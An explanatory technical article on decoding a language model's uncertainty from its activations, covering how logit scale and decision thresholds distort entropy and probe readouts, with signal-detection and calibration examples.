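# Reading a language model's uncertainty from its internals: separating knowledge from scale and criterion effects

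## What is being read, and what can distort it

Researchers train a language model to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To make each prediction, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone who has the model's weights can record. Much recent research aims to decode uncertainty from these activations. A model's output tends to be fluent whether or not it is right, so an internal signal that separated well-founded answers from shaky ones would let a hospital, for example, pass the shaky ones to a doctor.

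A readout is any rule that turns an activation into a score, a probability or an answer. The two most common kinds are lenses and probes. A lens turns an intermediate activation into a probability distribution over the model's whole vocabulary, roughly as if the model had to produce its next token from that point. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's final steps directly to the intermediate activation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to predict a property, such as whether an answer is correct. It typically returns one score per example instead of a distribution over the vocabulary.

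Either tool produces a number that depends on what the model knows, but also on how large the decoded scores are and where the threshold between the two answers sits. Both the threshold and the size of the scores can change while the model's knowledge stays the same.

### One question on its way through a transformer

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a yes/no task to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each prompt lists premises, states a candidate conclusion and asks for a one-word answer, YES or NO, on whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 candidate conclusions are valid. Each invalid one differs from a valid one by a single edit that changes its meaning, either adding or removing a negation or swapping two names.

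The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector at every position as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream this way and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself but every layer reads from it and writes to it.

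A layer has two working parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the last position, where the answer is about to appear, can draw on the premises. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network, transforms each position on its own. If h(0) is the starting vector, then the residual stream after L layers is, in a slightly simplified version of the formula that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give,

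h(L) = h(0) + Σ [attention(k) + MLP(k)], for k = 1 to L.

This sum is why lenses are possible at all. A vector from the middle of the stack is a partial total with as many coordinates as the finished one, so the model's last steps will accept it as input. (They will accept it whether or not its coordinates mean the same thing yet, which is a standing source of trouble.)

A final normalization first brings the vector to a standard size. LayerNorm, the classic version, subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*). The model then applies the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 rows of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small). Multiplying a token's row by the normalized vector, coordinate by coordinate,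 and adding up the products gives that token's logit, a raw score with no natural unit.

For the logic question only two logits matter, provided the decoder has to choose between YES and NO. Their difference is the margin:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO) = [w(YES) − w(NO)] · h,

where w(YES) and w(NO) are the two rows of the unembedding and h is the normalized final vector. Everything the layers have worked out about the premises reaches the answer through this one number. If m is above zero the answer is YES, and if it is below zero, NO. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, use the same quantity for two-way choices, with its sign as the choice and its size as the strength of the preference.

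To get probabilities, the model puts the logits through the softmax function. It divides every logit x by a temperature T, exponentiates, and then divides by the total so that the results sum to one:

p(v) = exp(x(v)/T) / Σ exp(x(j)/T), with the sum over all tokens j.

With only two candidates, this simplifies to p(YES) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)). At a temperature of 1, a margin of 1 gives YES a probability of 0.73, and a margin of 4 gives it 0.98. A higher temperature would move both probabilities towards one half and raise the entropy.

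Entropy is the last step, and the one that so many papers report. It condenses the whole distribution into a single measure of spread, in bits:

entropy = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v).

Entropy is 0 bits when all the probability is on one token, 1 bit when it is split evenly between two tokens, and about 15.6 bits when it is spread evenly over the whole GPT-2 vocabulary. With two possible answers, a logit margin of 1 gives an entropy of 0.84 bits, and a margin of 4 gives 0.13 bits.

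### Three routes to the same low entropy

*Lapras* (2026), a paper on language models for time series that reason in hidden vectors instead of written words, uses the measure in a typical way. It decodes every intermediate state through the model's own output head and computes the entropy of the result. It takes low entropy to mean that a state puts nearly all the probability on one token, which is true by definition, and high entropy to mean that a state has not yet committed to a continuation, which is an interpretation. Inferring knowledge from commitment would be a further and much less secure step.

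A little arithmetic shows how insecure. Suppose the margin on a given question has this form:

m = s × (e + b).

Here e is the evidence that the activation carries about this question, b is a lean towards YES that is the same for every question, and s is a scale that multiplies both. Adding b to every margin has the same effect as lowering the threshold from zero to −b.

| What makes the margin large | Evidence e | Lean b | Scale s | Margin | p(YES) | Entropy (bits) |
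|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| A large scale | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| A shifted threshold | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

Someone who sees only the last column, or the last three, cannot tell these cases apart. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes the general point that the entropy of a softmax depends only on the logits and the temperature, so two contexts can have the same entropy even if one repeats a pattern the model has learned reliably and the other requires an extrapolation its training data do not support.

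Both distortions have been observed in real models. Scale effects appear in several models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B, where Stolfo and colleagues found final-layer neurons that substantially change the entropy of the output but hardly affect the predicted token. The threshold was misplaced in Qwen3-0.6B, which answered YES to all 1,200 of the logic questions and so scored exactly 50%. Villuri and colleagues found that its margins were still mostly higher on valid conclusions than on corrupted ones, so the margins contained nearly all the information needed to tell the two apart.

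A single question can't show which of the three causes affected its margin, but a set of questions with known answers can, because each cause changes the margins differently. A constant lean shifts all the margins by the same amount, and a common scale multiplies them all by the same factor. Only better evidence widens the gap between the margins of valid and invalid conclusions relative to the spread within each group.

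### Two bell curves and a threshold

The standard tool for that comparison is signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, when psychologists and statisticians were studying how people detect faint signals. Researchers applied it first to listeners deciding whether a tone had sounded, and later to patients, witnesses and radiologists. It also applies to a language model, without assuming that the model perceives anything, because it requires only a score for each case and a division of the cases into two classes.

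We can picture the margins of the invalid conclusions as a bell curve, and those of the valid conclusions as a second bell curve that overlaps the first but sits further to the right. A vertical line marks the threshold, and every question whose margin falls to the right of it gets a YES. The hit rate, H, is the share of valid conclusions to the right of the line, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of invalid conclusions to the right of it.

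Two quantities describe the picture. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves in units of their standard deviation. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between the centres. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, who apply the theory to the question of when a model should act, give the usual formulas:

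d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. It takes a proportion and returns the point, in standard deviations from the mean, with that proportion of a bell curve's area to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas drop out of the picture in a few lines. Put the centre of the invalid curve at 0 and the centre of the valid curve at d', with a standard deviation of 1 for each, and put the threshold at t. The false-alarm rate is the part of the invalid curve above t, so z(FA) = −t. The hit rate is the part of the valid curve above t, so z(H) = d' − t. Subtract one from the other and t disappears, leaving d'. Add them, take half and change the sign, and what remains is t − d'/2, the distance from the midpoint to the threshold. A negative c therefore means a readiness to answer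 YES, and a positive c a reluctance. (All this assumes that the two curves have the same width, which the scores of real models often violate.)

Now let two observers judge the same 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid conclusions.

| | YES to valid | YES to invalid | z(H) | z(FA) | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer A | 840 (84%) | 160 (16%) | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| Observer B | 977 (97.7%) | 500 (50%) | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 74% |

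A and B tell valid from invalid conclusions equally well, but a leaderboard would rank A higher because its accuracy is ten points greater. The gap arises because B's threshold is one standard deviation further to the left, so B accepts nearly every valid conclusion but also half of the invalid ones. Moving the threshold back would raise B's accuracy to 84%, the same as A's, without B learning anything.

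Real models also show the converse, in that they can be about equally accurate but have opposite tendencies. On When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model calls an external tool when it should, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini reach balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.65 and 0.64. Dong and colleagues found that Gemma rarely calls the tool, even where it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it should not. The two models are about equally good at separating examples that need the tool from those that don't, so on this benchmark Gemma should call it more often and Phi less often, which the accuracy figures alone do not show.

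The formulas cannot measure the all-YES model's sensitivity. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, and z(1) is infinite. A common correction counts 600 out of 600 as 599.5 out of 600, which gives a c of about −3.1 and a d' of zero, as though the model could not tell the two classes apart. But d' is zero here because every answer is the same, and the margins behind those answers may still differ between the classes. Sensitivity therefore has to be measured from the graded scores.

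### Ranking and calibration

The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does this. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves across the full range of scores. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion has a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses the AUROC, defined the same way, as its main measure for probes on medical questions, with correct and incorrect examples as the two classes.

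For two bell curves of equal width, d' determines the AUROC. The difference between one random draw from each curve has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d'/√2. With d' = 2, the AUROC is 0.92 for both observer A and observer B, because they are at different points on the same ROC curve. On the logic questions, the all-YES model's margins have an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.5 for its answers.

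The choice of threshold can substantially affect a detector's accuracy. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) describes a detector for vision-language models that flags images in which a target object is missing. With a threshold chosen on one dataset and applied unchanged to another, the detector's balanced accuracy averaged 65% for a Qwen model. Choosing a new threshold using some of the new data raised it to 78%. For a Gemma model, the same correction raised it only from 71% to 73%. The detector ranked the images the same way before and after, so the gains came entirely from changing the threshold.

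The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by the same positive factor does not change it. This makes it useful for testing whether a score carries information, but it cannot show whether the score is usable as a probability. That requires calibration, which means, for example, that about 80% of the cases with a decoded probability of 0.8 should turn out positive.

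If valid and invalid questions are equally common, the calibrated probability that a question is valid is the height of the valid bell curve at that question's position, divided by the sum of the two curves' heights. With d' = 2, the valid curve is about 7.4 times as high as the invalid one at the centre of the valid curve, so 88% of the questions there are valid. More generally, at a distance of x standard deviations to the right of the midpoint, the calibrated probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−d' × x)). If a readout with an inflated scale multiplies the exponent by four, the questions at the centre of the valid curve get a probability of 0.9997 instead of 0.88. The order of the questions doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.92.

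Researchers usually summarise calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Cacioli (2026) argues in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that ECE conflates sensitivity and bias, which seems right. For example, a readout that returns 0.5 for every question in a balanced set has an ECE of zero but no ability to discriminate.

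*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which tested models on specialist examination questions and on case vignettes, reports the opposite combination. In one of those tests, the probabilities from Microsoft-Decision-1 separated its correct answers from its errors with an AUROC of 0.811 (a type-2 comparison, since the classes are the model's own right and wrong answers), but the calibration error was 0.331. Ranking answers by the model's confidence was therefore a decent way to choose which to check first, but the probabilities gave a very poor estimate of how many would be wrong.

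A small calibration error can still cause a threshold rule to send many correct answers to human review. In the same study, GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were too low, with calibration errors of 0.049 on the Spanish questions and 0.062 on the English ones. A rule that sent every answer with a probability below 0.90 to a human would have sent 37 Spanish answers, 34 of them correct, and 45 English answers, 41 of them correct. The model made four errors in each language, too few to estimate how well its probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones.

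### Present, expressed, used

A single decoded number thus leaves three separate matters open.

**Is the information present?** This line of work deliberately defines "knowledge" narrowly. For Villuri and colleagues, a model knows whether a conclusion is valid, at a given layer, to the degree that a linear classifier can predict validity from that layer's activations. Sensitivity and AUROC on held-out examples are the right measures of this because neither depends on the choice of threshold. A low value is weaker evidence than a high one because another readout might find information that this one missed.

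A readout's score can rank questions by uncertainty almost perfectly and still give badly wrong probabilities, or give the same answer every time because the threshold is misplaced. These problems can be found by checking the size of the logits, the position of the threshold and whether the probabilities match observed frequencies. The checks matter most when comparing entropies across layers, prompts or models, because the scale may differ between them.

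Barez and colleagues caution that lenses and probes mainly reveal what can be decoded from an activation, not whether the rest of the network uses it. Suppose a model does better on geography than on chemistry. A probe trained to predict correct answers could do well by detecting the subject of the question. It could then flag likely errors even if the information it decodes played no part in how the model chose any one answer. Kumaran and colleagues raise a related doubt about the margin. Although the margin determines the choice, it may predict correctness and still be a heuristic score that mixes relevant evidence with irrelevant features of the input. More accurate prediction cannot settle either doubt. The natural test for the probe is to change the activation along the decoded direction and see whether the answer changes. For the margin, it is to hold task difficulty fixed and see whether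 the remaining variation behaves as evidence should.

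## Checking how much of an entropy difference is scale

Studies of decoded entropy often hold the readout fixed and change the activation that goes into it. *Lapras*, for example, uses the same unembedding and temperature to decode the hidden states of a model that reasons in written tokens and the "continuous thoughts" of a model that feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input. Using the same readout does not guarantee the same logit scale, because components inside a transformer can make the vector that reaches the unembedding longer at one token than at another. If one kind of vector is longer, all its logits will be larger by the same factor, and its entropy will be lower even if both kinds rank the tokens identically.

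### How entropy responds to scale

The algebra is easier with the inverse temperature, β = 1/T, because multiplying every logit by β is the same thing as changing the scale. If z(j) is the logit of option j, its probability after rescaling is

p(j) = exp(βz(j)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(βz(k)).

This section measures entropy in nats, which use natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). Since ln p(j) = βz(j) − ln Z, the entropy is

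H = −Σ p(j) ln p(j) = ln Z − β E[z],

where E[z] is the average logit, weighted by the rescaled probabilities. As β rises, ln Z grows at the rate E[z]. Probability meanwhile moves towards the options with above-average logits, so E[z] grows at the rate Var(z), the variance of the logits under the same weights. The product rule then gives

dH/dβ = E[z] − E[z] − β Var(z) = −β Var(z).

A variance cannot be negative, so entropy falls as the scale grows, unless all the logits are equal. The order of the options doesn't change, because β is positive. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) give this derivation in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* and show that most other reasonable measures of spread behave the same way.

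The formula also shows how sensitive a distribution's entropy is to scale. *LogitScope* (2026), a framework for analysing a model's uncertainty token by token, reports varentropy, the variance of −ln p(j) across the options. The expression for ln p(j) above implies that varentropy equals β² Var(z), which is also the rate at which entropy falls per proportional increase in scale. If a distribution has a varentropy of 1.3, making its logits 1% larger lowers its entropy by about 0.013 nats. Anyone who already logs varentropy can therefore use it to find the entropies that a small change of scale would alter most.

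All this applies to a single next-token distribution, which is what a lens returns. The entropy of whole generated texts can rise as the temperature falls, as Mattei and Loureiro show with a two-token model. Its first token is 1 with probability 0.51. The second token is nearly a coin flip after a 1 and nearly certain after a 0. Lowering the temperature makes a first token of 1 more common, so more texts have an uncertain second token. Lowering it from 1/3 to 1/10 raises the total entropy from 1.06 to 1.08 nats.

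### Rescaling can change which item looks more certain

When questions have more than two options, multiplying all logits by a common scale can change the order of the items by entropy. For example, suppose two items have ten options each. Item A has two logits at 2 and eight at −6, and item B has one logit at 5 and nine at 0.

| Score | Item | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | A | 0.71 | 1.04 | 1.83 |
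| | B | 0.34 | 1.62 | 2.18 |
| Highest probability | A | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| | B | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Softmax margin | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | B | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

At a temperature of 1, B has the lower entropy. The two entropies have crossed by a temperature of about 1.27, and at 2 A's is lower by more than half a nat. Nearly all of A's probability is on two options, and the other eight are so far behind that a moderate rise in temperature barely increases their probability. B has a clear favourite, but its nine other options are only 5 lower in logit, so together they gain much more probability as the temperature rises. At a temperature of 1, the derivative of entropy with respect to temperature equals Var(z), which is 1.35 for B and 0.09 for A, so B's entropy is about sixteen times as sensitive to temperature.

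On the same logits, the ranking by highest probability does not reverse until the temperature is somewhere between 2 and 4. The ranking by softmax margin, the difference between the two highest probabilities, never reverses, because A's top two options are tied at every temperature. So which item the model is more certain about depends here on both the score and the scale.

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) saw the same effect in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, using a toy problem with four clusters of points. They multiplied a classifier's logits by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4. The predicted classes stayed the same, but rescaling changed the error rate among the points the classifier was most confident about, whether they measured confidence by entropy or by the highest probability. They call this disturbing because a researcher could make a confidence score look better or worse just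 by rescaling the logits, and they point out that there is no canonical scale.

In their own example, though, there is arguably a correct scale. The clusters are bell-shaped with a variance of 0.15, so the true class probabilities are the softmax of the logits multiplied by 1/0.15, or about 6.7. If the softmax probabilities are the true ones, ranking items by their highest probability is the best way to decide which answers to accept. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) uses this classical result to justify the highest probability as a baseline. A scale can be right or wrong when there is a true distribution to match, but in real tasks we rarely know that distribution, and often no single scale would reproduce it.

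### Two options, and scales that differ by item

With two options, changing a shared temperature T cannot change how items rank by entropy. The entropy depends only on the size of the margin divided by T and falls as that ratio grows, so the item with the larger margin has the lower entropy at any temperature.

A scale that varies between items can reorder even two-option questions. Suppose one question has a logit margin of 2 and another a margin of 1, with entropies of 0.37 and 0.58 nats. Tripling only the second question's logits raises its margin to 3 and lowers its entropy to 0.19, below that of the first. No single temperature can restore the original order, because it rescales both questions' logits by the same factor.

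Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, document a real case. Laya, the model they study, takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Its software divides the logits by a temperature that depends on the type of question and the number of options. The temperature is 1.76 for choices among three to five options but 0.5 for choices among eleven or more, so the questions with more options get a scale 3.5 times as large. On 1,065 synthetic test items, Laya's average confidence on the 12-option questions was 0.947, but it got only 72.2% of them right. On the three-to-five-option questions, its average confidence was 0.633 and it got 68.7% right.

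One temperature for all questions made things worse, raising the calibration error from 0.073 to 0.173, because the two groups needed opposite corrections. Refitting the temperature for each group worked much better. With a single confidence cut-off aimed at a 10% error rate, the original probabilities let Laya answer 6.9% of the items, with 13.0% of those answers wrong. After the refit it answered 46.3%, with 10.5% wrong. Nearly all of this gain came from no longer ranking the groups on one list: a separate cut-off for each group, applied to the original probabilities, answered 45.4%. (Another language model wrote and labelled the items, so "right" here means agreement with that model.)

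Scale can also vary from one item to the next without any such rule. Cattelan and Silva examined 84 image classifiers and found that some were accurate but very poor at flagging their own mistakes. One, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not reach a 2% error rate no matter how many images it declined to classify. Cattelan and Silva subtracted the mean from each image's logits, divided by their norm (a measure of their overall size), and used the largest result as the confidence. The classifier could then answer 55.3% of the images with a 2% error rate. Dividing by the norm amounts to giving each image its own temperature. The logits already contained the information needed to rank the predictions by reliability, but differences in scale between images had hidden it.

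### Cacioli's temperature sweep

*Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (Cacioli, 2026) is the most direct attempt to determine how much of a confidence result is due to scale. The experiment used small image classifiers, not language models, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. The networks use predictive coding, in which each layer predicts a neighbouring layer's activity and the network settles towards a state with low energy, which is its total prediction error.

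Such a network provides two measures of confidence, the usual softmax margin and an energy probe. The probe fixes the output to each of the ten classes in turn, lets the network settle and records the energy. Its answer is the class with the lowest energy, and its confidence is the gap to the second-lowest. Cacioli used the type-2 AUROC to measure how well each confidence measure separates right answers from wrong ones.

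The networks had 2.1 million parameters and came in three versions, each trained with ten random seeds. The first used cross-entropy, the usual loss, which is the negative log of the probability given to the right class. It never quite reaches zero, so a larger gap between the right class's logit and the others always lowers it. The second used mean squared error, which pulls the outputs towards 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest, so it doesn't reward large logits. The third used bidirectional predictive coding, which doesn't use cross-entropy either. Cacioli registered the main hypotheses before training, tested each network on 1,280 images and averaged the results over the seeds.

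| Training | Logit norm | Logit gap, top two | Softmax AUROC | Energy-probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.52 | 2.69 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| Mean squared error | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.836 | 0.799 |
| Bidirectional | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.824 | 0.832 |

The bidirectional version was meant to test whether richer settling dynamics help the probe. It could not, because its internal states moved only about 1.6 times as much as those of the standard networks, not the 10 times the plan required. Cacioli therefore treats it as one more condition without cross-entropy.

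Cross-entropy training makes the logits about fifteen times as large as those of the other networks, and it is also associated with softmax's largest lead over the probe. To test whether logit size explains that lead, Cacioli divided the logits of the ten cross-entropy networks by a range of temperatures, without retraining. A temperature of about 15 brings the logit norm down to that of the other networks.

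| Temperature | Logit norm | Softmax AUROC | Share of the lead removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.52 | 0.841 | – |
| 2 | 5.76 | 0.830 | 14% |
| 5 | 2.30 | 0.805 | 45% |
| 10 | 1.15 | 0.793 | 60% |
| 15 | 0.77 | 0.789 | 66% |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.786 | 69% |
| 30 | 0.38 | 0.784 | 71% |

In this run the probe scored 0.761, and softmax initially led it by 0.080. At a temperature of 15, the lead fell to 0.027. Cacioli attributes the 66% of the lead that disappeared to logit scale, and the remaining 34% to a better ranking that no rescaling would remove.

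### Why the curve flattens

The plateau near 0.784 follows from the softmax formula. When T is large, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T. With K options and a mean logit of z̄, each probability is then approximately

p(j) ≈ (1/K) × [1 + (z(j) − z̄)/T].

At high temperature, the softmax margin (the highest probability minus the second-highest) reduces to (z₁ − z₂)/(KT), where z₁ and z₂ are the two largest logits. K and T are the same for every image, so the margin ranks images by the gap between their top two logits. Raising the temperature further doesn't change that ranking.

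Other scores approach other limits.

| Score | Ranks items at very low temperature by | Ranks items at very high temperature by |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax margin | gap between top two logits | gap between top two logits |
| Highest probability | gap between top two logits | top logit minus the mean logit |
| Entropy | gap between top two logits | unweighted variance of all the logits |

Liang and colleagues prove the low-temperature limit for entropy and the highest probability, provided no two logits are tied, and the same reasoning covers the softmax margin. The softmax margin gives the same ranking at both temperature extremes, so if Cacioli's sweep had continued far enough below a temperature of 1, the AUROC would have fallen back to about 0.784 instead of improving further as the logits grew. The margin does better at a temperature of 1 than at either extreme because there it takes the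 other eight classes into account. Two images with the same gap between their top two classes get different margins if one of them also has a strong third candidate, and on these networks that extra information evidently helps to predict errors.

### Artifact or change of score?

The two thirds of softmax's advantage labeled "66% scale" was an artifact only in the sense that it depended on the temperature, a free parameter whose arbitrary value should not decide a comparison between two readouts. Heating the logits changed the score itself, gradually replacing one that uses all ten logits with one that uses two and is worse at spotting errors.

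The rest of the data also fit a change of score better than an artifact. The networks trained with mean squared error have a logit norm of 0.78 and still reach a softmax AUROC of 0.836. The cross-entropy networks reach only 0.789 when shrunk to the same norm, so small logits alone do not produce a low AUROC. Replacing cross-entropy with mean squared error cut softmax's lead over the probe from 0.082 to 0.037, mainly because the probe's AUROC rose from 0.760 to 0.799, while softmax's fell by only 0.006.

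The 66% figure depends on which quantity one matches. The norms differ by a factor of 15, but the average gaps between the top two logits, 2.69 and 0.49, differ by a factor of only 5.5. Matching the gaps instead would have put the temperature between 5 and 10, where the share removed is between 45% and 60%.

Cacioli warns that rescaling may affect scale and ranking at the same time, so the split is "an empirical approximation rather than a strict causal separation". The temperature test was also not planned in advance, and all the results come from one small architecture and one dataset.

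Other work suggests that ordinary recalibration reorders items much less. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, fitted temperatures to three kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. This consistently improved calibration but hardly changed how well the classifiers chose which images to leave unanswered. Averaging five separately trained networks helped more, because it did reorder the images. These findings are compatible with Cacioli's, because Rabanser and Papernot chose temperatures that make probabilities accurate, whereas Cacioli chose one that matches norms. In Cacioli's sweep, a temperature of 2 lowers softmax's score by only 0.011.

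### A procedure for comparing entropies

A researcher who finds lower entropy at a late layer than at an early one can use saved outputs alone to check how much of the drop is due to scale. If the raw logits weren't saved, log-probabilities work too, since Mattei and Loureiro show that rescaling either gives the same distribution.

The first check is to recompute the entropies and the AUROC for both layers over a range of temperatures, from well below 1 to well above it. If the layers' ranking reverses anywhere in that range, the original comparison depended on the scale.

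Then match the scales. Here is a small example with three options, in which matching means subtracting the mean logit and dividing so that every layer has the same norm as the early one. (Subtracting the mean matters because adding a constant to every logit changes the norm but not the softmax.)

| Layer | Logits | Entropy as decoded (nats) | Entropy after matching (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
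| Middle | 6, 3, 0 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| Late | 6, 0, 0 | 0.03 | 0.76 |

The drop from early to middle is entirely due to scale. Of the 0.80-nat drop from early to late, 0.08 nats remain after matching scale. Scaling the early layer up to match the late one instead would leave 0.11 nats, so reporting the whole sweep is safer than reporting a single percentage. With a real vocabulary, tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens dominate the norm. Matching on the candidate answers alone avoids this problem.

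If the right answers are known, a better way to match the layers is to fit a separate temperature to each. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularised this kind of fit, called temperature scaling, which chooses one temperature on held-out examples by minimising the average of −ln p(right answer). At the minimum, the average of E[z] across examples equals the average logit of the right answer. Substituting this into H = ln Z − β E[z] shows that the layer's average entropy equals its average loss. If the late layer's entropy is still 0.3 nats lower after fitting, its loss is also 0.3 nats lower, at least on the examples used for the fit. This should be checked on fresh examples. The fit also needs at least one example that the layer gets wrong, because otherwise the best temperature is zero.

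Fitting a temperature still does little to show which individual answers to trust. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that stop computing once a classifier on an intermediate layer is confident enough, and shows that calibrating each of those classifiers does not reliably improve the decision about when to stop. The comparison should therefore also include rank-based scores, namely the AUROC of the entropy at several temperatures and the AUROC of the raw gap between the top two logits. The AUROC of the gap stays the same under any shared temperature. If scales may differ between items, the comparison should also include a version with each item's logits divided by their norm. A difference between layers that persists across these scores and temperatures is not just a matter of scale, though one that appears only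 in the entropy at a temperature of 1 might be.

Rescaling cannot supply information that a score lacks. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested small models on identifying food in clean and degraded photographs, with four options to choose from. A temperature of 0.50, fitted on clean images, cut the calibration error on those images from 0.090 to 0.002. On severely darkened images, the same temperature raised the error from 0.650 to 0.756.

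Those figures fit the confidence that one of the models, Qwen2-VL-2B, stated in words, which stayed close to 0.9 whatever the image. Halving the temperature turns 0.90 into 0.99, which matches the model's accuracy on clean images, but its accuracy on dark images was 0.22. Raising the temperature would lower the stated confidence towards 0.5 but never below it, and the model would still be almost equally confident in its right and wrong answers. The average probability of the answer's tokens in the model's output distribution separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92 on clean images. On the darkest images the AUROC was 0.62, with a 95% interval that included chance, and rescaling the average probability cannot change how it ranks the images.

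## Finding what sets the scale inside a transformer

Rescaling saved logits can show that a difference in entropy is due to scale, but not where in the model the scale came from. Scale can differ even though the final normalization brings every vector to a standard length before the unembedding turns it into logits. Some of that length can lie in directions that hardly affect the logits. Because the total length is fixed, the rest shrinks when that part grows, and all the logits shrink too.

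### What normalization removes

LayerNorm's denominator is the standard deviation of the vector's coordinates. RMSNorm, the version in LLaMA and Gemma models, divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without subtracting the mean. In both, a vector ten times as long has a denominator ten times as large, so the factor of ten cancels. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, checked this on Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They multiplied its final hidden state by factors from 0.1 to 10, and the loss stayed essentially the same. When they skipped the normalization, the loss depended sharply on the factor.

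Now suppose that the final vector has two perpendicular parts. The visible part lies in directions that the unembedding converts into differences between logits, and the invisible part lies in directions that it maps to almost nothing. By Pythagoras, the total length is √(visible² + invisible²), and the normalization divides both parts by it. Up to a constant factor, each logit is therefore

logit = (token's row · visible part) / √(visible² + invisible²).

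| Visible length | Invisible length | Total length | Visible share | Margin | p(YES) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 12 | 12.4 | 0.24 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

Doubling both parts leaves the logits unchanged, but raising only the invisible part, from 4 to 12, multiplies every logit by 5/12.4, or about 0.40. A margin of 4 becomes 1.6, and the probability of YES falls from 0.98 to 0.83, even though the visible part, which holds all the evidence about the answer, hasn't changed. Raising the temperature from 1 to about 2.5 would have the same effect.

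(With LayerNorm the match to a temperature is not quite exact. LayerNorm's learned shift comes after the division, so it contributes a fixed amount to each logit that doesn't shrink with the rest. RMSNorm has no such shift.)

### Entropy neurons

Real models contain components that do this. A neuron in an MLP has an output vector, and when the neuron is active it adds a multiple of that vector to the residual stream. Developers usually train models with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which tends to shrink a long output vector unless it helps the model's predictions. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), in which Gurnee and colleagues coined the term "entropy neuron", describes a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium whose weights were among the largest in the model. Yet its direct effect on the logits varied less across the vocabulary than that of any other neuron.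 Adding nearly the same amount to every logit barely changes the probabilities, so the neuron's large weights seemed to serve no purpose.

When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at higher and higher values, the LayerNorm denominator and the entropy rose steeply, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. A neuron one layer earlier, whose output vector points almost the opposite way, had the opposite effect. In some cases more activation lowered the entropy, which Gurnee and colleagues took as a sign that the true mechanism may be more complicated. The geometry allows this. If the invisible part already points away from the neuron's output vector, adding some of that vector shortens the invisible part, and the logits grow.

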